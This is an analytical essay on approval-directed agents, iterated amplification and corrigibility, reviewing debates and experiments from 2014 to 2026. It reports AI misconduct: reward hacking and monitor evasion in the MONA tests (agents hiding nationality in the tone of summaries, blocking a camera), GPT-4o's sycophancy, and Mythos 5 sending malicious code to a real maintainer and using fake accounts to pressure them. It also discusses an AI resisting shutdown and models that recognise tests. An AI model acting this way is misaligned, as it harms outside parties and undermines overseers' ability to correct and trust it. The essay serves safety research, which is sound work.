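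The act-based idea helps with this problem because no agent in the series has to apply a complete account of human values to unfamiliar situations. Each agent only has to keep the disposition to do what its overseer wants, which includes asking when it is unsure. *Paul's research agenda FAQ* (Zhu, 2018), which Christiano endorsed as a reasonable representation of his views, describes the property to preserve as alignment plus extreme caution about whether one is aligned and cautious enough. Zhu expects a goal passed through a hundred well-meaning assistants without that caution to end up badly distorted, whereas agents that have it should each help correct the distortion, as in Christiano's basin of attraction.

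By 2018 the scheme had become iterated amplification. In *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) described a version for answering questions. In the amplification step, a human expert breaks a question into subquestions, gives each to a copy of the current agent, and combines the replies into an answer. In the distillation step, the agent learns to give the same answer without the subquestions.

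One of their test problems is to find where an item ends up after k applications of a permutation σ, which sends each item in a set to some item in the same set. H can look up a single application, so H finds σ²(x) with two lookups, and X learns to copy the results. Suppose H then needs σ⁴(1), where σ sends 1 to 3, 3 to 4, 4 to 2 and 2 to 5. H asks X for σ²(1) and gets 4, then asks X for σ²(4) and gets 5, which is the answer. X trains on many answers like this until it can find fourth powers directly, and H can then use X to find eighth powers. With an extra lookup when k is odd, five levels of this cover every k from 2 to 63.

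Errors can build up from one level to the next. If X gets 99% of the squares right, H and X together get only about 98% of the fourth powers right, so X has to become very accurate at each level before the next can depend on it.

To decide which of two transit systems a city should build, for example, H would ask X about costs, likely use and possible risks. H would also have to weigh these against each other, and X is meant to learn those value judgements from how H combines the answers.

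*AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification* (2017) compares the method to the one behind AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go program. AlphaGo Zero uses a neural network to guide a search through possible moves, trains the network to predict what the search finds, and then searches again with the better network. The rules of Go provide a training signal by determining who has won. Iterated amplification has to build its signal rather than reinforce an existing one, as OpenAI noted when it announced the 2018 work.

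The plan was always to keep the agents safe through oversight as well as copying. Zhu explains that each new agent should be stronger than the last but much weaker than the amplified team that trains it, so that the team can audit the agent's reasoning at random and penalise it severely for anything subversive. This works only if the team can see the reasoning, and Zhu lists making an AI system's reasoning comprehensible among the major open problems.

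### The 2018 experiments

Christiano and colleagues tested the method on five algorithmic tasks: computing powers of a permutation, finding distances in a graph of 64 points, tracing connections in a set of branching trees, evaluating chains of variable assignments, and adding up a function's values over every input that matched a pattern. A hand-written program replaced the human and split each question correctly. To consult that program less often, the researchers trained a second model to predict how the program would split questions and combine answers.

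X learned all five tasks almost as quickly as a system trained on the correct answers, though it needed somewhat more training steps and about twice as much computation per question. Amplification called the expert, a program that split the questions, only between 6,000 and 24,000 times, while ordinary supervised learning took tens of millions of examples.

The results were good evidence that the training loop can be stable when nobody supplies the answers, which was far from obvious because X learns from a target that depends on X itself. Christiano and colleagues chose problems with known decompositions, so, as they said plainly, the results do not test the harder assumption that people can split up interesting real-world tasks and that a model could learn to imitate them.

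Ought, a research non-profit, began to collect data on how people break down tasks. Christiano sat on its board, according to Filan, who interviewed him for the podcast AXRP. Christiano went on to run OpenAI's language model alignment team and later moved to the Alignment Research Center.

### Good parts and a bad whole

Yudkowsky had already challenged the assumption that the experiments left open. MIRI (2018) published his critique, with Christiano's replies inserted, on 19 May, five months before the paper. Yudkowsky's general complaint was that he saw no single concrete setup in which all of Christiano's answers were true at once, even though Christiano could answer each objection separately.

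Yudkowsky mainly disputed the idea that a large system inherits alignment from its small parts. In an earlier conversation, Christiano had described such a system as people who each live for one day and pass around one another's phone numbers, with no one seeing the whole picture. Yudkowsky called this a "Chinese Room Bureaucracy", after John Searle's thought experiment in which a person who knows no Chinese follows instructions that produce fluent Chinese. He argued that if the system can understand Chinese when the person doesn't, it can also pursue bad ends when the person is good, because people can apply their values only to things they understand.

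Yudkowsky asked how such workers could invent Hessian-free optimization, a method for training neural networks that has no obvious everyday metaphor, if each worker started the day knowing arithmetic and could get as far as algebra by evening. He couldn't see how they would arrive at the method except by operating, step by step, a machine whose thoughts they did not understand. They would then be unable to tell whether it was using the method for good or evil.

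Christiano replied that misalignment comes from specific optimisation pressures, and said he was not claiming that a system of aligned neurons is aligned. He wanted to build weak agents free of harmful optimisation, combine them in ways that add ability without introducing harmful optimisation, and repeat. He agreed that aligned agents could together carry out unaligned optimisation, which would put everyone "back to square one". He thought the real disagreement was about how far people can decompose intellectual work, and he hoped to settle it by experiment.

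Zhu gives an example of how decomposition can go wrong. An operator wants to raise YouTube's revenue, and one group of agents proposes increasing views as a subgoal. Another group, which doesn't know what the views are for, pursues the subgoal by counting each view three times.

Yudkowsky also doubted that a group of less intelligent minds could match a much more intelligent one. He wasn't sure that a system of people with an IQ of 90 who live for one day would ever invent the wheel. Zhu defends the opposite view with a calculation. Suppose someone with an IQ of 180 who knew only arithmetic could prove Fermat's last theorem in 2,000 years, and that each drop of 20 points makes progress 100 times slower. A person with an IQ of 120 would then need 2,000 × 100³ years, or two billion. The calculation assumes that a slower mind will eventually succeed, which is what Yudkowsky doubted.

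Yudkowsky was more enthusiastic about imitation. A developer can easily check that a program solves a Rubik's Cube, but it is much harder to check that it does nothing else, such as secretly sending mobile phone signals. An exact imitation of a trustworthy person would avoid this problem because it would have only that person's intentions. But Yudkowsky, like Taylor and colleagues, thought that imitating an expert can be harder than learning the expert's skill. An AI that could imitate people perfectly would probably already be a superintelligence, and its makers would need some other way to make it safe.

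Christiano agreed that he could not rely on perfect imitation. He was counting on smarter overseers with insight into how the weaker agent thinks, and on techniques that prevent rare but disastrous failures. If Yudkowsky could convince him that either was impossible, he would largely accept that his approach was doomed. He also granted that the approach would almost certainly fail if it were even ten times slower than unaligned AI.

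Yudkowsky concluded that the scheme could not produce a powerful aligned AI unless its makers already had an aligned superintelligence, though he still recommended giving Christiano as much money as he could use. Christiano accepted most of the difficulties as real but thought that MIRI's own research would run into them too. AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano* describes a similar disagreement. MIRI thought his proposals obscured the core difficulty of alignment, and he was not yet convinced that there was a deep difficulty.

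### What "short-term" came to mean

In 2019 Wei Dai, who had long commented on Christiano's work, questioned him about the term "short-term preferences," which the whole approach depended on. Christiano had argued that people with aligned AI could match the strategies of unaligned AI systems and so keep their share of influence over the future. Dai thought this conflicted with the approach, because an AI that respects its user's short-term preferences also respects the user's mistakes and may lose to one that doesn't.

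Christiano answered that by a short-term preference he meant something more like "acquire flexible influence that I can use to get what I want" than "Start a car company, I hear those are profitable". Dai pointed out that this was much broader than Christiano's earlier examples, such as making an appointment for Tuesday. To Dai, Christiano seemed to rely on very narrow preferences when he argued that his agents were safe and much broader ones when he argued that they could compete.

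In reply, Christiano distinguished preferences-as-elicited, which are what people say they want when asked, from preferences-on-reflection, which are what they would want after long, well-informed thought. He wrote that corrigibility concerns short-term preferences-on-reflection. Users often can't tell whether they are really in control, so their wish to stay in control makes sense only as a reflective preference. "Short-term" still meant that the preference was about what happens next, though people may judge what happens next by its distant consequences. When another commenter asked whether the agent would therefore feed people sweets and ignore their health, Christiano said he did not mean that.

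Christiano also clarified his use of "narrow". He first said he had used the word only for a kind of value learning. After Dai quoted the original essay on act-based agents, Christiano conceded that he had used it there for preferences, to mean what he now called "short-term", and apologised for the confusion.

A later forum discussion illustrates these terms with AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess and other games. Its long-term preference is to win. Its short-term preference is the move its network ranks highest before any search, and its short-term preference-on-reflection is the move it would choose after an enormous search. If the network ranks castling highest, but a long search gives a 55% chance of winning with a knight move and 48% with castling, the program prefers the knight move on reflection.

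With perfect reflection, the value of each move is the true probability of winning after it. A program that follows this preference plays the same moves as one that pursues victory directly, so the contrast between act-based and goal-directed agents disappears. Christiano similarly thought the difference between short-term and long-term preferences mattered little for an AI that estimates reflective preferences perfectly, and mattered mostly for the ways in which an AI might fall short.

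The new definition also changes a promise in the original essay. As Arbital preserves it, the essay said the process would remain comprehensible to humans, and an agent would not take an action if people couldn't understand how it helped them achieve their goals. Suppose a user wants flexible influence, and the agent plans forty small investments whose combined effect no human can follow. An agent that follows elicited preferences would not make the investments, because the user sees no point in them. An agent that follows preferences-on-reflection could make them, because the user would endorse them after enough thought, even if nobody ever does that thinking.

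So the promise does not hold under the 2019 definition, at least as Christiano first wrote it. Dai suggested what might replace it by distinguishing plans that people can understand from plans that they can only evaluate. They evaluate the second kind by following a procedure with AI assistants that produces a score, but they may never understand the reasons for the plan. Efficacy had required only that they could evaluate plans. Christiano added that approval, imitation and narrow value learning were not meant to exceed the overseer's abilities. They were candidates for the distillation step, and the AI that people used would learn from a much smarter, amplified overseer. That makes the approach more competitive, but the user then has to trust the assistants' evaluation, and Yudkowsky's question about large systems and their parts also applies to the assistants.

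Dai pointed out that an AI might resist a user's attempt to shut it down if it believed that the user would, on reflection, want it to keep running. Christiano replied that following reflective preferences is different from being corrigible, and that designers might want to enforce corrigibility in every case for robustness. If they did not, he hoped that an agent that declined to be corrigible would either be doing something better by the user's own standards or be making a mistake that a smart enough agent would avoid.

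Dai answered that this required more than corrigibility being easy to learn. The AI would also have to learn the right way to reflect and apply it to the right person. Christiano agreed that the AI still had to be trying to do the right thing, and said the approach seemed most likely to fail by producing an AI that wasn't.

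## Tests and reassessments, 2020–2026

Whether an AI tries to do the right thing depends largely on what its training rewards. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an action gets credit for later rewards, so the agent learns to plan for them. Arthur learns only from Hugh's rating of each action. By 2020, alignment researchers treated this as one form of myopic training, in which developers reward each action separately and give it no credit for later rewards. They hoped that an agent trained this way would have no incentive to gather power or prepare a deception for the sake of later rewards.

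### Ngo's argument against myopic training

Richard Ngo argued in 2020 that myopic training does not remove those incentives by itself. If a supervisor approves of actions because of their expected consequences, those consequences still shape the training signal. Suppose an agent collects berries, and its supervisor correctly believes that more land means more berries. If the supervisor approves of acquiring land for that reason, the agent learns to acquire land, just as it would if it were rewarded for berries.

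If approval is perfect, the two kinds of training are interchangeable. Suppose an action's approval equals the number of berries the agent will collect if it takes that action and then acts as well as possible. An agent that always takes the most approved action then behaves exactly like one that plans for the most berries. If there are few enough actions to compare, the supervisor could also calculate rewards from approvals. The reward for a step is its approval minus the highest approval available at the next step. Walking to a bush with five berries has an approval of 5, and so does picking the first berry, so the walk earns 5 − 5 = 0. Picking the first berry leaves four, so it earns 5 − 4 = 1.

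Ngo also pointed out that the supervisor now has to work out the consequences of each plan, which ordinary reinforcement learning leaves to the agent. Training with a one-step horizon also does not guarantee an agent that thinks only one step ahead. A network may learn to plan because planning helps it find actions that the supervisor likes, and some of those actions may be manipulative.

Rohin Shah accepted much of this but still saw a reason to prefer approval. A small error in a reward function can make a catastrophe the best available option, but a small error in approval is unlikely to. If the berry collector starts trying to take over the world, the supervisor sees this and disapproves. The supervisor could also penalise the attempt through rewards, but Shah thought people were better at judging actions than at writing reward functions. This is Christiano's crater argument applied to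 training, and it again relies on the supervisor recognising the takeover attempt. Imitation avoids part of the problem because the training signal measures how closely the agent's action matches the overseer's, so manipulation isn't scored by its results. An imitator might still learn to plan ahead internally.

### DeepMind's experiments

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, tested a version of this idea at Google DeepMind, with Shah as senior author. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". They cited Christiano's 2014 proposal as having a similar aim, which they made precise enough for experiments. The two training objectives are:

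- Ordinary reinforcement learning: choose the action that maximises the reward now plus the expected sum of later rewards.
- MONA: choose the action that maximises rᴵ + rᴬ, where rᴵ is the immediate reward and rᴬ is the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects.

A MONA agent can still carry out long plans, but it learns them from the overseer's foresight, not from their outcomes. The method targets multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high score through an unwanted strategy that takes at least two steps. Farquhar and colleagues proved that, under their model of incentives, a MONA agent has no incentive to control later states or rewards. It still has an incentive to control the approval it is about to receive, for example by misleading the person who gives it, so MONA does not resolve that part of Ngo's objection.

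They compared the methods in three environments, two of which used the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash. In these two, both methods used the same rewards and differed only in whether the reward for the second step also trained the first.

In the coding task, the model first wrote ten test cases for a programming problem and then wrote a program to pass them. Another language model scored the tests for correctness but not for how much of the problem they covered. Ordinary training produced correct but trivial tests, so its programs scored well in training but badly on better tests that the researchers had held back. MONA scored lower in training but higher on the held-back tests. The researchers had prompted the model to act as a "bad programmer" because its earlier training had left it little to learn from the task.

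The loan task tested for hidden communication. The model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then decided whether to lend using only the rewritten text. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. In the invented data, the right decision matched the sign of the applicant's cash flow 70% of the time and matched nationality every time. For both the ordinary agent and the MONA agent, the monitor's penalties fell below 0.002 on a scale of 1. But the ordinary agent scored higher than it could have without knowing nationality, because it had learned to encode nationality in the tone of its summaries. It described a Welsh teacher with an income of $61,468 and expenses of $61,113 as having a very low debt-to-income ratio. When the researchers changed "Welsh" to "English", it described the same finances as leaving "very little disposable income". Swapping nationalities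 greatly reduced the ordinary agent's score but didn't change the MONA agent's.

The last environment was a small grid with two blocks, a hole and a camera. Pushing a block into the hole earned 1 point, each step subtracted 0.01, and the episode ended when the camera saw a block go in. An agent that first blocked the camera's view could push in both blocks, which raised its total score if it took fewer than 100 extra steps. The MONA agent pushed in one block, as intended. Agents that optimised over more steps were more likely to block the camera. When the researchers added noise to the approval signal, the agent had to optimise over more steps to do the task well, but even with a lot of noise, some number of steps let it perform well without blocking the camera.

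The results support Christiano's distinction between judging an action and rewarding its results, and another experiment shows that a developer can easily fail to preserve it. Farquhar and colleagues replaced the approval in the loan task with an alternative that seemed sensible. They let a frozen copy of the model finish the task and scored the first step by the result. The agent again learned to hide nationality in the summary, this time for the frozen copy to use. They concluded that approval must depend on whether a plan seems good to the overseer, not on what happens when somebody carries it out.

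This matters for amplification, which gives the overseer powerful assistants. Farquhar and colleagues consider an overseer who delegates predictions to a market. Traders might notice the hidden nationality and correctly predict a high score without explaining why. The overseer would then unknowingly approve the cheating. Christiano's assistants would have to explain their predictions as well as make them.

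MONA's agents will generally earn less of the measured reward, almost by definition, and will miss good strategies that people can't understand. The paper's example is AlphaGo's "Move 37" against the Go champion Lee Sedol, which baffled experts during the game and later looked brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025, for which they thought better monitoring was enough. The method also doesn't prevent cheating within a single step. In the coding task, a program could list the expected outputs of its tests. Designers therefore have to keep each step small enough to judge, which makes Rice's question about what counts as one action a practical one.

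The experiments are good evidence that the mechanism works when its designers know which cheat is possible. The designers built each environment to contain a particular multi-step cheat, and the language-model tasks had only two steps. It is still unclear how much ability a MONA agent would lose on long, open-ended work.

### Approval from ChatGPT's users

OpenAI trained GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, partly on users' immediate reactions, though it did not build the model as an act-based agent. On 25 April 2025 it released an update that flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The company began withdrawing the update three days later.

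The update had added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes OpenAI's explanation that the changes weakened its primary reward signal. According to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, some testers had thought the model seemed slightly "off", but the company launched it because users in comparison trials liked it.

In Christiano's later terms, a thumbs-up is a preference-as-elicited. Somebody may enjoy hearing that a bad business plan is brilliant and press the button, but on reflection want honest advice. The complaints suggest that many users wanted something else, although the people who complained may not have been the ones who pressed the button, and nobody measured anyone's considered preferences. Christiano's approval-directed agent would predict the rating Hugh would give after several hours' thought. That rating is a much better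 target than a quick reaction, but much harder to collect from hundreds of millions of people.

The fast withdrawal fits Christiano's expectation that people can notice and correct moderate errors. MONA would not have prevented this error, because a model can flatter someone in a single reply.

### A model that knew better

Christiano argued that even a crude model of people would predict that they object to serious harm. That prediction keeps people safe only if it determines what the agent does. An incident in July 2026 showed that Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic had not built as an act-based agent, could predict that people would object to an action and take it anyway.

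The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, asked Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. The model had access to the real internet and ran without the cyber safeguards that Anthropic puts on its general-release models. In nine of 43 runs, it took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting the code. No real-world harm resulted, according to UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026).

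Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the attack in simulation. On a long task, a model works from a summary of what it has done so far. The researchers edited this summary to add evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. They then either let Mythos 5 continue or asked it about the situation. After about four edits, on average, it answered more often than not that the attack would be harmful and out of scope. But when left to continue after 16 edits, it still attacked in every sample. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in three of 25 samples.

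So Mythos 5 could make roughly the judgement that Christiano expected of a crude model of people, and it attacked anyway. An approval-directed agent can't do this, because by definition it takes whichever action it predicts the overseer would rate highest. But developers try to instil that rule in a large neural network by training rather than writing it in, and a network may learn to answer a question correctly without learning to use that answer when it acts.

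Alternatively, Mythos 5 may not have made the judgement at all while working on the task. Across the models that attacked, only 11% to 57% of attacking runs contained any explicit reasoning about real harm. Mythos 5 also found poor reasons to think the maintainer was fictional. It noticed that the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant and inferred that the maintainer was an AI, though plenty of human programmers use such assistants. All the clearly invalid justifications that Järviniemi and colleagues found favoured the conclusion that would permit the attack. They called this "motivated reasoning" and suspected that training for task completion caused it, but their evidence for this was indirect.

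This is a problem for act-based agents too. If the part of Arthur that predicts Hugh's approval learns to favour whatever finishes the task, Arthur can follow its predictions exactly and still do something Hugh would hate. Internal oversight might catch this if the overseer can recognise a bad inference.

### Does the basin hold?

Christiano argued in 2017 that a roughly corrigible agent helps its developers make it more corrigible. Max Harms, who shares the aim of making repeated correction possible, denied in 2024 that corrigibility emerges from satisfying a person's local preferences. Harms would instead make corrigibility the agent's direct goal by having it seek to empower the person in charge without manipulating them. If that person is careless about staying in control, an agent that serves only their present wishes might let them lose it, whereas Harms's agent should still try to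 preserve it. Harms nevertheless expected almost-corrigible agents to help with their own correction, and so kept the idea of a basin of attraction around corrigibility.

*The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss* criticises both versions. It compares AI developers to engineers who build a new kind of cargo ship but can test it only on a lake. The customer needs a ship that will survive an ocean storm after ten years of wear. To build one, the engineers have to estimate forces that no lake can produce and work out how strong each part must be. If they only fix the leaks and loading problems that appear on the lake, they will run out of visible faults long before the ship is ready.

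An AI system faces difficult conditions after it has helped with ten large research projects, improved itself, and thought hard about why it does what it does. Developers can train away each bad behaviour they see, but they may not know whether they have removed the cause or taught the system to pass the test. A system that is still trying to help can warn them about faults it notices, but both it and the developers are mostly guessing about faults that appear only in new conditions.

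Some of the essay's examples apply directly to approval-directed agents. A person may act well by imagining what a mentor would think. If they consult the imagined mentor only when they think the mentor knows more, they will stop consulting the mentor once they know enough themselves. If they know the mentor's blind spots, they can do things the mentor wouldn't notice but would reject on reflection.

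The essay considers several replies. One is that better tools for inspecting models and better theories of training improve the odds, even if they guarantee nothing. The essay accepts this but expects the gains to level off quickly. Another is that developers can keep testing and retraining slowly as the system's circumstances change, so that no jump is large. The essay answers that a system more capable than human researchers could recognise the tests and behave well during them. A third is that developers can read a model's written reasoning, but a desire that emerges only when it becomes achievable won't appear there beforehand.

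Järviniemi and colleagues ran into the testing problem when they gave eight models 100 simulated hacking exercises and measured how often each tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider. Mythos 5 did so in 60% of samples, its successor Mythos 5.1 in 0.3%, and the later Opus 5.5 never. Anthropic may have found and fixed the fault, but the newer models were also much more likely to suspect that somebody was testing their alignment, so the researchers couldn't tell how much of the improvement was real.

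I think the warning about tests is well supported, but the essay's conclusion that this path is "near guaranteed to fail" has much less support.

The essay's argument relies on imagining flaws that could survive testing and judging how likely they are, a method that the essay says can exaggerate the danger. The slower approach also seems stronger than the essay suggests if developers can catch a change in the system before it becomes good at hiding such changes.

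Christiano's own emphasis has shifted towards eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), the problem of getting an AI to report truthfully what it knows. In a comment that the essay quotes, he guessed that ELK was usually the better problem to work on, and gave the example of a system that lies about whether somebody has tampered with a sensor. He thought that "honestly tell me what's going on" came close to the core of corrigibility, so he was changing his approach to the problem more than retracting his earlier view. Mythos 5 makes the connection between honesty and corrigibility look looser, because honest answers did not make the model stop, though they would have helped an overseer who asked in time.

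### Byrnes and the imagined overseer

In March 2026 Steven Byrnes, who studies the safety of AI that works like a human brain, tried to separate approval-direction from amplification. He had never believed amplification would produce very powerful AI. But he thought the original intuition about approval might still have some value, and he explained why using a distinction Abram Demski had drawn in 2018.

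In Demski's "easy problem of wireheading", an agent that maximises the output of its utility function may rewrite the function to give a higher number. The remedy is to have the agent evaluate plans with its current function, which gives a low score to rewriting it. In the "hard problem", the agent maximises a human's evaluation and may deceive or brainwash the human to improve it. Approval-direction applies the same remedy by having the present human evaluate the plan, since a person who has not yet been brainwashed dislikes the idea.

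Byrnes argued that people sometimes work this way. In his example, Alex admires Hugh, who values honesty, and Alex takes pride in being honest. Alex would love Hugh's approval and could perhaps get it by tricking Hugh into thinking Alex is honest. But while considering the trick, Alex imagines Hugh being appalled by it and drops the plan. Byrnes hypothesizes that the pride comes from an innate reward in the human brain, which he calls "Approval Reward". If he is right, some people already have a kind of approval-direction, so it is compatible with powerful general intelligence.

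Byrnes left open two difficulties that Demski had raised. The first is that a real human can't inspect the millions of plans a year that even one person considers, let alone plans expressed in an AI's own concepts. The AI therefore needs a learned substitute for the human, and nobody knows what happens when the substitute's judgements differ from the person's. The second is that the substitute is limited by what the person understands. If an AI inventing new nanotechnology considers an idea in physics that its supervisor has never heard of, the substitute can't usefully judge it. Christiano's answer to both was amplification, which Byrnes rejects, and Byrnes said he did not know whether his own analogy led to a solution.

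A commenter asked what would correct the imagined approval if it drifted from what is actually good. Byrnes replied that he was not proposing a plan. He wanted to understand how a brain can produce this kind of motivation, since some people keep to their self-image even when they expect the people they care about most to despise them for it.
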